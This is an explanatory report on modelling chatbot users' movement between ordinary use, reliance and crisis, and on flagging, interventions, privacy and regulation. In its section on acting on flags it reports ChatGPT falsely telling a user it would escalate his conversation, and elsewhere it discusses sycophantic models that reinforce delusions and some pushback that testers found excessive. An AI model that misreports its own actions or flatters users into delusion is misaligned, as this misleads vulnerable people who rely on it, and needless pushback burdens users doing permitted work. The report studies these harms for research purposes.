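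### Survival studies of chatbot users

Two survival studies of chatbot users time when people stop using the chatbot, not when they come to harm. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People who phrased their requests in more varied ways early on kept using the chatbot for longer. The paper also defines a group of 2,032 "core users", who had at least 10 sessions spread over at least 15 days. Comparing how long core users and others stayed would be circular, since nobody could join the core group without staying 15 days. The paper's survival analysis includes both groups but leaves out anyone with three sessions or fewer. A WildChat user who changed networks would also seem to have left.

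Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, fitted a Cox model to the chat histories of 36 students to study when they stopped using ChatGPT. None of the records was censored, meaning that every student was counted as having stopped, which the researchers attributed to how they collected the data. If a student's last donated message is treated as the end of her use, she will seem to have quit even if she opened ChatGPT again the next morning. Students who often had to reword their prompts or ask for clarification tended to stop sooner.

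If deluded users react to disagreement as these students did to friction, some of the people who most need help will stop using a less sycophantic chatbot, and its logs will contain fewer delusional spirals partly because they left. A company that tests such a model on half of its users should therefore follow up with a sample of the people who leave each version.

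## How can multistate models follow escalation and recovery?

A multistate model sorts users into a few states and estimates how often users move between these states, including back to better ones. It keeps following users after their first serious sign, whereas a survival analysis of first signs stops there. The woman who believed that a chatbot could put her in touch with her dead brother recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT and relapsed three months later. A survival analysis of first signs would miss both her recovery and her relapse.

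Researchers have to choose the states, and their choice affects the results. In *Hidden Markov models for alcoholism treatment trial data*, Shirley, Small and colleagues (2010) ask whether two days of heavy drinking with a sober day in between count as one relapse or two. Alcohol researchers disagree, and their definition changes the relapse rate they report. In *Five-year follow-up on a sample of gamblers*, Grall-Bronnec, Guillou-Landreat and colleagues (2021) report that definitions of a gambling relapse range from a single bet to three or more lapses.

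A multistate model can also treat leaving the chatbot as a state. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes cancer studies that separate death after a recurrence from death without one. A chatbot study could similarly separate people who quit while well from people who quit in crisis, although researchers would have to contact them to tell the two groups apart.

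### A three-state example

Suppose a company sorts its users into three states each month: ordinary use, where the chatbot is a convenience; reliance, where the user needs it for comfort; and crisis, where the user is distressed or deluded enough to need outside help. A transition probability is the chance that someone in one state will be in another after a fixed time, here a month.

| State this month | Ordinary use next month | Reliance next month | Crisis next month |
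|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Reliance | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Crisis | 0% | 20% | 80% |

If 1,000 people start in ordinary use, 40 are reliant after a month. During the second month, 12 of those 40 recover, 2 enter crisis and 26 stay reliant, while another 38 people become reliant. After a year, about 110 people are reliant and 23 are in crisis, but about 48 have been in crisis at some point. A study of first crises would therefore report a risk of 4.8%, while a survey at the end of the year would find 2.3% in crisis, and both figures would be correct.

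The shares eventually settle at levels where equal numbers of people move in each direction:

4% × share in ordinary use = 30% × share in reliance

5% × share in reliance = 20% × share in crisis

Since the shares must add up to 100%, they are 85.7% in ordinary use, 11.4% in reliance and 2.9% in crisis. These shares stay the same even as individuals move between states.

Now suppose that monthly recovery from reliance falls from 30% to 15% with a new version of the chatbot, and the people who would have recovered stay reliant instead. The table compares this with a change that leaves recovery at 30% but makes people become reliant twice as often.

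| | Ordinary use | Reliance | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.7% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Recovery from reliance halves, to 15% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Onset of reliance doubles, to 8% | 75.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

When the recovery rate halves, crisis rises to 5.0% even though nobody escalates faster. Reliant users still have a 5% chance of entering crisis each month, but the average spell of reliance now lasts 5 months instead of 2.9. The share of these spells that lead to crisis rises from one in seven to one in four. A company that tracked only the two escalation rates would see no change.

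The last two rows have identical results, so researchers could not distinguish slower recovery from faster onset with a survey at one point in time. Following individuals would show the difference, because twice as many people become reliant each month in the last row as in the row above it.

The harm also takes time to appear. Six months after recovery halves, the share of users in crisis has risen to only 3.6%, with about a third of the eventual increase having occurred.

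### Transition rates and the Markov assumption

People don't change state only at the end of a month, so many multistate models use transition rates. A transition rate is the hazard of one particular move:

λₖₗ(*t*) = P(in state *l* at time *t* + Δ*t*, given in state *k* at time *t*) / Δ*t*, as Δ*t* shrinks towards zero

Here *k* is the state a person leaves and *l* is the one they enter. The example would have four rates, one for each possible move. Ordinary survival analysis is the special case with two states and movement in only one direction.

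Most of these models start from the Markov assumption. *Multi-state models for investigating possible stages leading to bipolar disorder* defines this as assuming that a transition rate doesn't depend on how long someone has been in their current state or which states they were in before. The assumption seems unlikely to hold in the example. It would give a person who has been reliant for a year the same 30% chance of recovering next month as someone who became reliant last week. It would also make a reliant user who has just come out of crisis no more likely to return to it than one who has never had a crisis.

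The assumption can fail even if no individual's chances change. Suppose 100 people become reliant, of whom 50 have a 60% chance of leaving that state each month and 50 have a 10% chance. In the first month, 35 leave. Only 20 of the remaining 65 are from the group with the 60% chance, so about 16 or 17 people leave in the second month, or about 25% of those remaining. Reliance appears harder to escape the longer it lasts, but only because many of the people who leave easily have already left.

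One way to test the Markov assumption is to add a person's history to the model and see whether the predictions improve. *Sickness absence transitions among Swedish twins with back, neck or shoulder pain* did this for the move from sickness absence to a disability pension. The time people had spent in the starting state, before their sickness absence, clearly affected that move, so the assumption failed. The researchers then restarted the clock at every transition, which produces a semi-Markov model. The rate can then depend on how long the current absence has lasted, but this change doesn't by itself account for the earlier period that the test had shown to matter.

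### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

The Aalen-Johansen estimator extends the Kaplan-Meier method to several states. Each time someone moves, researchers divide the number of people making that move by the number who were in the starting state and still under observation. They put these fractions into a table like the one for the three states, and then multiply the tables together in order of time:

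P̂(*s*, *t*) = (I + ΔΛ̂(*u*₁)) × (I + ΔΛ̂(*u*₂)) × … × (I + ΔΛ̂(*u*ₘ))

P̂(*s*, *t*) is the table of estimated probabilities of being in each state at time *t*, given the state at time *s*. Each *u* is a time when someone changed state. I is the identity matrix, which represents everyone staying in their current state, and ΔΛ̂(*u*) adjusts it for the changes at time *u*.

Suppose a study with monthly data is observing 50 reliant users at the start of March. During the month, 10 recover and 3 enter crisis, so the reliance row in March's table shows 20% recovering, 74% staying reliant and 6% entering crisis. If five of those still reliant then leave the study, April's calculation excludes them. Multiplying the monthly tables adds up the probabilities of every route a person could take, such as recovering in March and becoming reliant again in April.

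*Joint analysis of duration of ventilation, length of intensive care, and mortality*, a study of COVID-19 patients, warns that the estimator depends on the Markov assumption. According to Gorfine and colleagues, however, the estimated share of people in each state is valid even when the assumption fails, provided that everyone starts in the same state and people leave the study for reasons unrelated to their condition. A company could therefore use the method to estimate how many new users will be in crisis after a year, but it should be more careful about predicting what will happen to users who are reliant today.

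Researchers can use landmarking for that prediction. They choose a date, keep only the people who were reliant at that time, and follow them forward. *Analysis of Complex Survival Data* (2022) explains that comparing the result with the standard estimate also tests the Markov assumption, since a large gap suggests that history matters. But landmarking discards everyone who was in another state on the chosen date, which makes rare moves hard to estimate. *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* (2020) proposes applying landmarking only to the moves for which the assumption fails.

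### Uneven gaps between observations

A long gap between observations hides some moves and makes others look more abrupt. If the company in the example checked its users every two months, about 1 in 500 ordinary users would seem to have jumped straight into crisis, because nobody saw them pass through reliance. Others would become reliant and recover without anyone noticing. With yearly checks, 83% of reliant users would be back in ordinary use at the next check, compared with 30% with monthly checks. Researchers can't compare recovery rates from two studies without allowing for the time between observations.

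Transition rates can handle uneven gaps between observations because they give a probability for a gap of any length. If the rates are constant, the probabilities after time *t* are P(*t*) = exp(Q*t*), where Q is the table of rates and exp is the matrix exponential. Gorfine and colleagues demonstrate a similar method, with rates that can change at set times, on 305 people with psoriatic arthritis. The patients were supposed to have X-rays every two years, but the actual gaps varied widely.

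This works only if the timing of an observation gives no further information about the person's condition. Clinic patients may come in early because they feel worse. The problem is more serious with chat logs, which record a person's state only when they choose to write. Someone who chats mainly on sleepless nights will look distressed all the time. Researchers also shouldn't record a silent month as ordinary use, since people stop writing for bad reasons as well as good ones.

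### Hidden states and false transitions

In a multistate model, a single classification error can create two false transitions, one into a state and one back out. Suppose 900 users are in ordinary use, 100 are reliant, and nobody changes. Each month, a classifier wrongly labels 5% of the ordinary users as reliant and misses 20% of the reliant ones, and its errors are independent from month to month. It labels 125 people as reliant in the first month, and about 59 of them as ordinary in the next. About 59 others switch from ordinary to reliant. A researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that 47% of reliant users recover each month and 6.7% of ordinary users become reliant.

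Real classifiers can miss far more than 20%. Nguyen and colleagues combined three language models without giving them any examples to learn from, and the combination detected only 44% of the messages that showed emotional distress after a conflict. With so many messages missed, a user who stayed distressed for months could seem to recover repeatedly.

A hidden Markov model treats a person's true condition as a latent state, which researchers can't observe directly. It combines the probabilities of moving between true states with the probabilities of each label given the true state. *Prognosis of high‐risk human papillomavirus‐related cervical lesions* used one because a pathologist can misread a sample and lesions can improve as well as worsen. Researchers estimate both sets of probabilities together by looking for the values that best explain everyone's sequence of labels.

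A simplified example shows how labels change the model's estimates. It leaves out crisis but keeps the 4% chance of becoming reliant, the 30% chance of recovering, and the same error rates. The user was definitely in ordinary use last month. If the classifier labels her as reliant this month, the probability that she is reliant is only 40%. If it labels her as reliant again next month, the probability that she is reliant then is 87%. If next month's label is "ordinary" instead, that probability is 8%, and the estimate for this month falls from 40% to 24%.

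The model can separate errors from real changes because random errors usually reverse immediately, while real changes tend to last. It will therefore count persistent errors as real changes, such as repeated false flags on a thriller writer's conversations, so people still need to read a sample of the conversations.

Shirley and colleagues applied a hidden Markov model to 240 people in a trial of naltrexone, a drug for alcohol problems, who recorded their drinking daily for 24 weeks. The hidden state represents how vulnerable a person is to drinking. A vulnerable person may stay sober on a given day because no temptation arises, so in this model a relapse is a condition that makes heavy drinking more likely, and one sober day doesn't end it. They also gave each person their own transition probabilities, which helps avoid mixing people who recover easily with people who don't.

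Participants didn't report their drinking on 17% of days. The model assumes that these gaps don't depend on the hidden state, given everything else the researchers recorded. The assumption would be wrong if people stopped reporting when they relapsed.

### How often do people recover from gambling and gaming problems?

Researchers have followed recovery and relapse for longer in gambling and gaming than in chatbot use. Bellringer, Janicot and Ikeda (2023), in *Changes in some health and lifestyle behaviours*, analysed four yearly interviews with 2,770 adults in New Zealand. From one year to the next, 49% of risky gamblers became non-problem gamblers, while only 6% of non-problem gamblers became risky. If people move at steady rates, 49% a year corresponds to a recovery rate of roughly 6% a month, much slower than in the three-state example.

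These rates are close to the false rates the imaginary classifier produced when nobody changed, so some of the movement may be measurement error. The study counted anyone who scored at least 1 out of 27 on a gambling questionnaire as risky, so a slightly different answer to one question could move a person between groups. Much of the recovery may also have been from mild problems. The interviews asked about the previous year, so someone who stopped gambling soon after one interview could still count as risky at the next.

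Bellringer and colleagues found that worsening and recovery had different predictors. People who continued to use cannabis moved into risky gambling at about twice the rate of people who never used it, but cannabis use did not clearly predict whether risky gamblers recovered. Continued hazardous drinking predicted slower recovery. *KanQuit*, a trial with 750 smokers, also shows why researchers should estimate each move separately. *Simultaneous evaluation of abstinence and relapse using a Markov chain model* reports that the programme helped people to quit but had no clear effect on relapse, probably because the data included too few relapses.

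Recovery is often temporary. Grall-Bronnec and colleagues followed French gamblers with yearly interviews for up to five years. Of 87 people who had recovered from gambling disorder and attended at least one later interview, 38 relapsed. People who had gambled in the month before an interview were more likely to have relapsed by the next one.

*A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* (Krossbakken, Pallesen and colleagues, 2018) fitted a hidden Markov model to three yearly surveys of Norwegian teenagers, beginning with 2,059 people aged about 17. It estimated that over two years, 35% of addicted gamers stayed addicted, 53% became "problem" gamers, with fewer signs of addiction, and 12% joined the comparison group, who had neither gaming problems nor heavy involvement. A study with only two states, addicted and not addicted, would have counted all 65% who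 left the addicted group as recovered, although most of them still had problems.

The model also estimated that nobody moved from the comparison group into any of the gaming groups. The researchers suggest that gaming problems begin earlier in life, but the model may instead have treated some real new cases as measurement errors. Dropout may have affected the recovery figures, because addicted gamers had about 4.6 times the odds of missing both later surveys.

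Earlier studies estimated that anywhere from under 1% to 84% of gaming addicts were still addicted after two years, so it would be unwise to apply a recovery rate from gaming to chatbots.

### Choosing replies for their later effects

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, use a hidden-state model to choose a chatbot's replies. They describe a user's relationship with the chatbot in five stages:

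1. The user treats it as a tool.
2. The user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
3. The user adapts their behavior to its apparent social role.
4. Emotional attachment extends into daily life.
5. The chatbot displaces human relationships, which the researchers count as harm.

The system can't observe which stage a user is in, so it keeps a probability for each stage. After every message, it checks whether the user attributes an inner life to the chatbot, treats it as a social partner, discloses something vulnerable, or describes the chatbot replacing other people. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities based on these cues and its own last reply.

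The system chooses among five kinds of reply, ranging from encouraging companionship to directing the user towards other people. It evaluates sequences of two to seven future replies. It rules out a reply if no sequence that could follow it keeps the estimated risk of harm over eight turns below a limit, such as 5%, under all three models of how the user might react. From the remaining replies, it picks the one that leaves the largest number of safe and useful ways to continue the conversation.

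The researchers tested this in 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns, with users of low, medium and high susceptibility. The table gives results for a planner that considers two replies at a time with a 5% limit. Harm is the share of conversations that reached the last stage, even if the user later recovered.

| How the system chooses replies | Harm | Helpfulness, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the reply with the highest helpfulness score | 99.8% | 1.00 |
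| Encourages or validates 70% of the time | 67.7% | 0.76 |
| Redirects the user when an advanced stage seems likely | 4.3% | 0.67 |
| Limits the risk at the next turn, using only the latest message | 2.7% | 0.67 |
| Limits the risk at the next turn, using the whole history | 3.3% | 0.68 |
| Plans ahead | 2.7% | 0.67 |

Planning ahead did no better here than a simple filter that looked only at the latest message. It helped much more when the researchers made the most protective reply less effective, which makes sense because avoiding a bad stage is more valuable when it is hard to leave. Harm was then 2.7% with the planner and 17.8% with the filter that used the whole history. When the planner considered seven replies at a time, harm was 0.2% with the planner and 9.0% with the filter, with almost the same helpfulness.

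The percentages depend on transition rates that the researchers assumed, so they don't estimate how often real chatbots harm people. The researchers set the chance of moving up a stage after a neutral reply at 6% per turn, and acknowledge that this figure isn't in the literature. They assumed that encouraging companionship makes such a move 7.4 times as likely, which gives about 44% per turn before adjusting for the user's susceptibility. With a rate that high, almost everyone reaches the last stage within 30 turns. They set the chance of moving back a stage at one in eight, based on how long effects lasted in the model of mutual influence fitted to delusional chat logs. Those effects concern delusional messages over a few turns, so they may be a poor guide to how people recover from an attachment.

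The helpfulness scores are also assumptions. Picano and Niyato gave encouraging companionship the highest score, 1.00, and directing the user towards other people the lowest, 0.25, although a lonely person might well benefit more from being directed towards other people.

The simulation gives some support for using a person's history. The planner's best guess about the user's stage was wrong on 44% of turns, compared with 66% when it used only the latest message. But a language model wrote the messages used to link cues with stages, and the simulated users moved between stages according to the same kind of model the system assumed, with only modest differences in the rates. Picano and Niyato conclude that their approach still needs validation on longitudinal data, meaning records of real people over time.

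### What a chatbot study would need

To estimate these rates, a study would have to link each person's conversations across months and, where possible, across accounts and rival chatbots. It would also have to interview people at fixed dates, whether or not they had used the chatbot recently. The interviews would show what state people were in during periods without conversations, and researchers could use them to check the classifier's labels. The French gambling study is a good model, though yearly interviews would be too far apart for episodes that can develop within weeks.

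Changes can also be sudden. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) describes sessions in which a chatbot abruptly feels alienating, or in which a user unexpectedly feels a genuine connection. In that study, the two kinds of shift were not equally easy to observe. Short questionnaires after some conversations could help establish when such shifts happen between interviews.

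*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes a useful format for recording each interaction: the person's state before and after, the state of the AI system, how it delivered its help, the context and the time elapsed.

Researchers also need the date of every change to the chatbot, including new models and changes to its memory or instructions, so they can estimate separate transition rates before and after each one. The comparison would be stronger if the company gave each update to a random half of users first.

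Such a trial could detect slower recovery long before it could detect more crises. Suppose the new version halves monthly recovery from reliance, as in the three-state example. With accurate labels, researchers would need about 120 reliant users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a month. Since 11.4% of users are reliant, each group would need roughly 1,000 users in total. To detect the resulting rise in crisis after six months, from 2.9% to 3.6%, they would need nearly 10,000 per group.

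## What should be done when one user's record looks worrying?

Most flags on individual users will be false, even if the classifier is good. Suppose 1,000 of a company's million users (0.1%) are in serious trouble. A classifier that reads each user's whole record catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the flagged users are in trouble. It also misses the other 200 users in trouble.

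A rate of 0.1% is realistic, since it lies between OpenAI's weekly estimates for possible psychosis or mania and for heightened attachment. For rarer dangers, a much smaller share of flags is correct. If ten of the million users are planning violence, the same test correctly flags eight of them and wrongly flags roughly 10,000 other users, so only about 1 flag in 1,250 is correct.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose trained reviewers read the records of all 10,790 flagged users, recognise 90% of the people in trouble and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. That leaves 720 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so 59% are correct. But the reviewers would miss another 80 people in trouble, and they would read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were fine. At 20 minutes a record, the work would take about 3,600 hours. A company with 900 million users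 would have 9.7 million records to read.

The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first. If half of the false alarms come from people like the thriller writer, whose messages reviewers would also misread, the second check leaves about 5,200 false flags, and only 12% of the remaining flags are correct. Asking the person how they are would add more information than rereading the same messages.

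Whether 7% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is in trouble, *B* the good that a response does for someone in trouble, and *H* the harm it does to someone who is fine. Responding is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The classifier alone produces about 12.5 false flags for each correct one, so *B* must be more than 12.5 times *H*. After the reviewers' check, *B* need only be about 0.7 times *H*. The table lists the main responses, roughly from least to most intrusive.

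| Response | Who learns of the concern | Likely harm from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More careful replies | Nobody | A cooler or duller conversation |
| Suggesting a break | The user | Annoyance |
| Showing a helpline | The user | Annoyance or embarrassment |
| Human review | Company staff | A stranger reads intimate messages |
| Alerting a trusted contact | A friend or relative | Exposure, and perhaps a strained relationship |
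| Telling the police | The police | A frightening visit or worse |

Anthropic sets a very low threshold for showing a helpline banner. According to its protocol for suicide and self-harm, the banner also appears for people who are writing fiction about suicide or trying to help someone else. These would be false alarms if the aim were to identify people in danger, but they barely inconvenience a novelist.

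### More careful replies

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives more detail about the safety summaries of earlier chats that ChatGPT has used since May. A separate model writes the summaries, which are short factual notes about signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% when the warning signs were spread across conversations.

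This is a narrow form of user-level tracking. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so Micky Small's belief in her soulmate would probably not have led to one. They can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could affect a user's later conversations until it expires.

Getting a chatbot to stop agreeing is harder than getting it to respond well to a crisis. In December 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which its models continued real conversations that older Claude models had begun. In conversations about mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. In conversations where the older model may have been sycophantic, it corrected course 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had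 not selected the second set for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It attributed Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, though testers sometimes found that pushback excessive.

Anthropic later found half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with role play and creative writing about suicide. A user's history should be most useful in those ambiguous cases, because it may show whether the user is only playing a role or writing fiction. Shimgekar's team also reversed the drift of simulated users by giving the chatbot a delusion score, though real people may react differently.

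A companion chatbot that suddenly becomes distant may hurt the person it is meant to protect. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, cite earlier research on distress caused by abrupt refusals. One of the 2,428 Reddit posts they collected describes a long emotional dependence followed by distress after a platform change. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, and also describe model updates destabilising established relationships. Neither study can show how common this is. But people attached to a chatbot are more likely than others to be flagged for dependence, and a cooler conversation may seriously harm them.

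Ideally the chatbot would stop agreeing with the user but remain kind. This is difficult to build because training a model to be warm makes it substantially more sycophantic, according to evidence cited by Vecchione and colleagues. A company could at least avoid changing the chatbot's behaviour overnight, and run a randomised trial to see whether gradual changes cause less distress. It should also avoid abandoning people during a crisis. Anthropic has given some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but directs them not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk.

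### Breaks and offers of help

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after extended use. Claude users can schedule their own break reminders and set quiet hours, although they can dismiss both.

The best evidence on breaks comes from a much stronger intervention. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the reduction lasted at least two weeks after people resumed using AI. People who took the longer break also spent more time socialising and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

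A reminder that the user can dismiss with one click may do much less. The participants also used AI mostly for work, and 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use. Someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort might find two weeks without it distressing, or might benefit more than anyone in the trial did. Imposing such a break on a flagged user based on this result would be unwise.

Hours of use are a poor trigger for these reminders. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage data (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). Because only 28% answered twice, the study could easily have missed people who got much worse. Still, a company that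 sends reminders to its heaviest users will mostly interrupt people who are fine.

A user who is offered help may not be able to get it. Many of the people in Vecchione's study had turned to a chatbot because therapy was too expensive or had a long waiting list. One could not afford $200, or even the reduced rate an online service offered. Telling such a person to see a therapist won't help unless the chatbot can point to something free. Participants also often kept using chatbots despite recognising the risks, so a warning alone may not change much.

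Helplines are free, and Anthropic's banner directs people to services in more than 170 countries through its partner ThroughLine. Anthropic has published results on Claude's replies, but not on how many people contacted a helpline or whether it helped them.

### Telling another person

OpenAI launched its trusted-contact feature for adults in May 2026. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains, it is optional, and the contact has to accept the role first. An alert then involves these steps:

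1. Automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. Trained reviewers look at the case, ideally within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that self-harm came up in a worrying way. It contains no chat details or transcripts.

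This is a sensible way to limit the harm from false alarms, but it works only for people who have set it up. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, where it was not yet available, the chatbot suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures.

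Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her focus groups, who had experienced suicidal thoughts, liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden, and doubted that a chatbot could overcome this. The people who enrol may therefore differ from those most at risk, so comparing users who have a contact with users who don't wouldn't be enough to show whether the feature prevents suicide attempts. To find out, OpenAI could invite a random group of users to enrol, then compare everyone it invited with everyone it didn't.

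Trusted Contact doesn't cover delusions or dependence, and extending it to them would need care. The software developer described by Treuer and Incze believed that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot had sent him an alert, she might have taken it as proof.

When a conversation is flagged for possible violence, OpenAI's reviewers also look at the surrounding conversations and any pattern of behavior over time. They can ban the user, who can appeal. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, a standard it has interpreted more broadly since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry public reaction when OpenAI first disclosed that it reported some users.

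A classifier's alarm should never be enough for a police report, given the earlier figure of 1 correct flag in 1,250. Reviewers need specific evidence, such as a real target or steps taken outside the chat. Even then, a broader standard that catches more dangerous people will also send the police to more harmless ones. OpenAI should publish how many of its referrals turned out to be justified, as far as it can learn this from the police.

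A flag also helps only if someone acts on it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it would escalate the conversation inside OpenAI. A user who asks for help is much less likely to be a false alarm than one flagged by a classifier, so a chatbot should at least direct that user to a working reporting channel.

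### The privacy cost of following one person

Detecting escalation requires linking a person's conversations, which privacy-preserving research, such as Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, usually avoids.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) shows how far the two aims conflict. Anthropic let teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, each study about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The teams wrote questions, such as whether the chatbot pushed back on the user, and Claude answered them for each conversation. The teams received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations, and Anthropic dropped any group that was too small.

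Each study also drew a new random sample, which makes it harder to identify someone by combining results. Anthropic writes that it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported longitudinal research. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Their failure is reassuring about separate conversations, but a linked history is much easier to recognise. Thousands of people may ask about a divorce, but few will also ask about a rare illness and a job in a small town within a few months.

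The case for monitoring is strongest when nobody else knows that something is wrong. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 after confiding her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Companies already link a user's conversations to personalise replies, so it would be odd for them not to check whether the same conversations show her getting steadily worse.

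However, people may stop confiding in a chatbot that watches them, or move to one with weaker safeguards. The records may also reach people with whom the user never meant to share them. According to OpenAI's report on government requests, the company received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations or other data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 62 of them. Its policy is to disclose user data in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. These numbers are small, but a stored score for delusion or dangerousness would give police and opposing lawyers something new to request. Vecchione and colleagues found that users expected privacy that the law doesn't guarantee.

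Vecchione and colleagues would rather hold companies responsible for the design of their chatbots than for how they respond to crises. A less sycophantic model helps people whom no classifier would have flagged, and nobody has to read their messages. Age limits also avoid judging any individual's chats. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI announced it would end open-ended role play for users under 18. This removes a risk for the whole group, although the company does have to establish who is under 18.

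Chatbot design should come first, but it won't be enough, because people can become ill whatever the chatbot does. The objections to monitoring apply mainly to human review and permanent scores, and are weaker against automatic notes that expire soon and affect only the chatbot's replies. A reasonable default would be to allow such notes for everyone, tell users about them, and ask permission before using a user's linked history for anything else, except when someone's life is in immediate danger.

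### Opt-in tracking and independent access

Users can do some of the tracking themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a dashboard that summarises a person's topics and habits over the past 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. The dashboard leaves out incognito chats and conversations connected to health tools, and Anthropic doesn't use the results for any other purpose. However, Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges high-level summaries can still reveal sensitive patterns, for instance to someone who shares the user's computer.

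A dashboard like this could show someone that half of their chats now take place after midnight, or that they have mentioned friends less each month. But its usefulness depends on the user's judgement, and a person in a delusional spiral may see the chart as evidence of progress. It would be more useful to let people decide in advance, while they are well, what should happen if their habits change in a particular way. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask the chatbot to become more cautious, and to alert her sister, after three nights of continuous use. She would identify her own warning signs better than a general classifier would, and she would have agreed to the consequences.

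Moore and colleagues recommend giving independent researchers access to company records of harm. Studies would then not have to rely on people who donate their chat histories, who are not typical users. The terms of Anthropic's pilot seem workable. Outside researchers chose the questions and could publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

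A similar arrangement could measure escalation. The company would link each user's conversations on its own servers and release only the number of people who moved between states each month, leaving out small groups. Outsiders would need to check the classifier and the linking, perhaps using volunteers' chat histories. Nobody outside the company would read the conversations of users who hadn't volunteered, and researchers would have rates of escalation and recovery for ordinary users, which they now lack.

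### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish the details. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

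The law doesn't require companies to track users over time. A chatbot can satisfy the referral rule by responding to one message, and the three-hour reminder applies within a continuing interaction. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they made each year, without any personal information. The state will be able to see whether that number rises, but it won't be able to tell ten referrals for one person from one referral each for ten people, so it won't know whether anyone is getting worse.

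New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. It also requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Neither state requires companies to look for emotional dependence or delusions.

In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards to "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs", as Moore and colleagues quote the letter. They also asked companies to notify users who had been exposed to such outputs, which would require a record of who received them. But the letter does not have the force of law, and a record of harmful replies would not show how the user changed.

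Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in the same month came much closer to requiring user-level tracking. They would have providers of humanlike chatbots assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. A provider could assess emotion from a single message, but it could hardly judge dependence without following the person over time. The draft therefore raises the privacy problem that the American laws avoid. A company would have to monitor everyone's intimate conversations to find the few people who need help, and the Chinese state could then demand what it found.
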